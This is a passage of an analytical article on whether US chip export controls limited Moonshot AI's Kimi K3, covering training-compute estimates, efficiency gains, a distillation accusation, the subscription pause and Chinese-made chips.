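| Kimi K3, pre-training, middle estimate | 1.9 × 10^25 | 31 | 210 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 1.0 × 10^26 | 167 | 1,117 |
| Claude Fable 5, in Nesov's example | 3.0 × 10^26 | 501 | 3,352 |

If Alibaba supplied H200s, Moonshot could match the training compute of most Claude models in under six months. It would need more than 16 months to match Nesov's figure for Fable 5, and by then Anthropic would have released a better model. With H20s, Moonshot would need about three years to reach even 10^26 FLOP.

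Nesov also guesses that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, half his earlier estimate. He inferred this from prices and likely profit margins, so the number is rough. If it is about right, a cluster of 20,000 H200s is not much smaller than the one Anthropic used to train some of its best models from earlier in the year.

The gap between the companies' total computing power is much wider. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, according to the estimate Denain and Wu used. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour they assumed for Chinese companies, $5 billion would rent 190,000 to 380,000 Hopper chips for a year. OpenAI's spending was 14 times the estimated $350 million annual rent for Alibaba's cluster, and it came two years before K3's release.

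About $480 million, or 9.6 percent, of OpenAI's research spending went to the final training of models it released. That is less than one and a half times a year's rent for the Alibaba cluster, so comparing only final training runs would make OpenAI and Moonshot look similar in size and hide most of the difference between them.

Suppose one company has 20,000 H200s, another has 285,000, and each trains a model with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the middle estimate of K3's compute. Even if the smaller company used its chips for nothing else, it could do only about 12 runs of that size in a year, while the larger one could do about 168. The larger company could test many more designs before choosing one, start again if a run went badly, develop several models at once and still have chips left to serve customers.

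Experiments also lead to better algorithms, which reduce the compute the next model needs. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to algorithms, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, 10^26 FLOP at Anthropic would produce a better model than 10^26 FLOP at Moonshot. A final training run may therefore be small because the company used a lot of compute on earlier experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how AI companies allocate their computing power, as one of three measures of progress inside them.

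Anthropic's disclosure also gives critics of chip controls a good argument. If companies can build leading models with less compute than outsiders thought, a government has to keep chip numbers very low to stop them. The LessWrong user backslashN said the news was bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most capable models need. In his example, algorithms that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed for a model like Fable 5 to a third, which is still 10^26 FLOP.

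The effect of chip controls depends heavily on how fast better algorithms spread. An American company's advantage from running more experiments lasts only while it keeps the results to itself. Once others learn a method, they can use it without repeating the failed experiments behind it. Chip controls can slow a Chinese company's own research, but they don't stop it from using published methods.

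### What the 2.5-fold efficiency gain means

Moonshot reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2. Moonshot AI bases this on scaling-law curves. To draw one, researchers usually train a series of models of increasing size and plot the compute each one used against its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A better design gives a lower curve. If the gain is 2.5-fold, then for any amount of compute C:

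loss of the K3 design at C = loss of the K2 design at 2.5 × C

A K3-style model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP should therefore predict text as well as a K2-style model trained with 10^25.

The 2.5 figure covers a narrower improvement than the launch post's phrase "converting compute into intelligence" might suggest. It is based on loss, which does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan explains, so it leaves out any gains Moonshot made in that later stage. It also leaves out the time saved by software such as MoonEP, because it doesn't measure how busy the chips were.

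The gain didn't make K3 cheap to train. K3's pre-training took between 3 and 10 times as much compute as K2's, or about 6 times in the middle scenario. Together with the 2.5-fold gain, that should have produced a model as good as the K2 design with about 15 times K2's compute. On a scaling curve, each doubling of compute reduces the loss by roughly the same proportion, so the two contributions can be compared by their logarithms:

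log 2.5 ÷ log 15.5 ≈ 0.33

Moonshot's efficiency gains account for about a third of K3's improvement in pre-training, and additional compute for the other two-thirds. Efficiency's share is 44 percent in the low scenario and 28 percent in the high one. Because compute contributed more than half of the improvement in both scenarios, K3 is poor evidence that clever design can replace chips.

Moonshot credits the gain to K3's new attention and expert layers, links between distant layers, and better training methods and data. Some of these ideas came from DeepSeek. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 uses DeepSeek-V2's way of compressing text in memory and builds on DeepSeek-V3's method of balancing the load between experts. The controls did not stop Moonshot from using this research. But Moonshot has also published its own methods, so American companies can adopt any they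 did not already have.

A chip shortage gives engineers a reason to save computing power, and many people argue that this made Chinese companies efficient. Fortune (2026) reports that developers without the most powerful chips had to get more out of weaker ones, and suggests this may have helped keep Chinese models cheap. But companies evidently pursue efficiency without a shortage too, since Anthropic has far more money for chips and also credits better algorithms for much of its recent progress. Moonshot might have found the same improvements sooner if it had been able to run more experiments.

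### The accusation that Moonshot copied Claude

Michael Kratsios of the White House gave another explanation for K3's quality in his post on 22 July. He wrote that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, an American model, by training K3 on its answers. He described a "sophisticated internal platform" for "large scale distillation against US models" and said Moonshot had switched between methods of access to avoid detection, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. He distinguished this from legitimate distillation, which he considers fair.

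Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment at the time, but the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. By 28 July, Moonshot had still not publicly addressed his separate claim about its chips, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

Kratsios did not publish evidence with his post. Anthropic had also accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of using millions of exchanges with American models as training data. Axios reported that accusation on 17 July, the day after K3's launch, so it probably concerned earlier activity. Anthropic's accusation makes Kratsios's claim more believable, but it does not show that Moonshot used Fable's answers in K3. Both accusers have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with Moonshot and Kratsios was defending American policy.

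Moonshot says it distilled nine specialised versions of K3 into the final model, but that doesn't rule out the use of outside models at another stage.

Distillation could not have replaced most of K3's training. If Moonshot had collected 10 million answers from Fable, each 10,000 tokens long, it would have had 100 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 15.5 trillion in the lowest estimate for K3's pre-training. Moonshot would still have needed thousands of chips for the rest of the training.

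A small number of good examples could matter much more in post-training. A model that learns by trial and error may fail at a difficult programming task hundreds of times before it succeeds. If developers can show it a successful attempt by a stronger model, they save the computing power that most of those failures would have used. The chips that produced the example belong to the American company or its cloud provider, so in effect a Chinese developer gets some use out of chips it could not buy.

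K3's test scores suggest that Moonshot did more than imitate Fable. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 beat Fable by 91.2 to 88.0 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and by 77.8 to 76.8 on Program Bench, a programming test. K3 would be unlikely to surpass Fable if it had learned those skills only from Fable's answers. But Moonshot could have trained K3 on the model's own attempts at some tasks and on Fable's answers for others.

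If the accusation is true, K3 is better than what Moonshot could have built with its own chips alone. Copying would also help Moonshot stay close behind American companies more than it would help it take the lead, because it can copy only what they have already released. Chip controls would then matter most when Moonshot tried to develop an ability that no available model had.

### What the subscription pause shows

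People who think the controls are working often point out that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching K3. The company raised $3.5 billion in July, so a lack of money was probably not the main reason.

The pause is weaker evidence than it looks, because any company can run short of capacity when a product is more popular than expected, and a new cluster takes time to arrange even for a buyer who faces no restrictions. US rules also still generally allowed Moonshot to rent Nvidia chips in other countries in July. Moonshot's months of searching afterwards are stronger evidence, especially the Indonesian plan that it reportedly dropped when the United States tightened those rules.

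K3's price is also consistent with a chip shortage, since a company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to offer a discount. Moonshot charges $3 for a million tokens of new input and $15 for a million tokens of output, and running the full set of Artificial Analysis tests on K3 cost $2,437. Unlike DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, K3 was not released as a cheap substitute for American models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). But K3 is also a very large model, so Moonshot might have charged as much even with plenty of chips.

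Although Moonshot is short of chips, other companies can run K3 because its weights are published. American cloud companies can buy as many Blackwell chips as Nvidia will sell them and, subject to K3's licence, offer the model to their own customers. The controls therefore limit Moonshot's sales more than they limit the use of its model. Chan points out that wide adoption can increase a company's influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve everyone. But Moonshot loses income it could have spent on training K4, unless the cloud companies agree to share their revenue.

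### Could Chinese chips replace Nvidia's?

The controls would lose much of their effect if Moonshot could do the same work on Chinese chips. It can already run K3 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Moonshot made this easier by storing K3's weights in a compact four-bit format, which it says it chose for "broad hardware compatibility".

Training is harder to move off Nvidia's chips because thousands of chips have to work together, and a fault or slow connection in one part of the cluster can hold up the rest. Some of K3's software, such as FlashKDA, also works only on Nvidia's chips.

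Meituan, one of Moonshot's investors, reportedly trained its LongCat 2.0 model on Chinese-made chips. If that is right, a Chinese company can complete a large training run without Nvidia. But outsiders would need to know how much compute LongCat 2.0 took, how many chips Meituan used and for how long to judge whether Moonshot could have trained K3 the same way. A company might accept a slower run because it wanted to depend less on American suppliers or because it could not get Nvidia chips.

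AI models may make the change easier by rewriting the software. Moonshot tested how well models rewrite kernels, including for a chip from another vendor, which Moonshot did not name. K3 did about as well as Fable 5 overall. In one case, K3 cut a calculation's running time from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. That example used Nvidia's programming system, but a model that could do the same for Huawei's chips would remove some of the work that keeps developers with Nvidia.

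Cheap electricity also helps Chinese companies partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, provided that Chinese manufacturers can produce enough. Less efficient chips use more power for the same calculation, but Fortune reports that power costs less in China than in many parts of the United States.

Moonshot does not yet seem to see Chinese chips as a full replacement for Nvidia's. It has reportedly looked for Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and Europe, at the risk of American sanctions. It would have little reason to do so if Huawei could supply an equally good training cluster in China.

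Chinese chips can still help Moonshot by freeing Nvidia chips for training. Serving users takes a large share of an AI company's computing power, and Chinese chips can already handle that work. Alibaba or Moonshot can therefore free Nvidia chips by moving users to chips from Huawei or T-Head. By August, T-Head alone had shipped at least 25 times as many AI chips as the reported cluster has, although each may be much slower than an H200.
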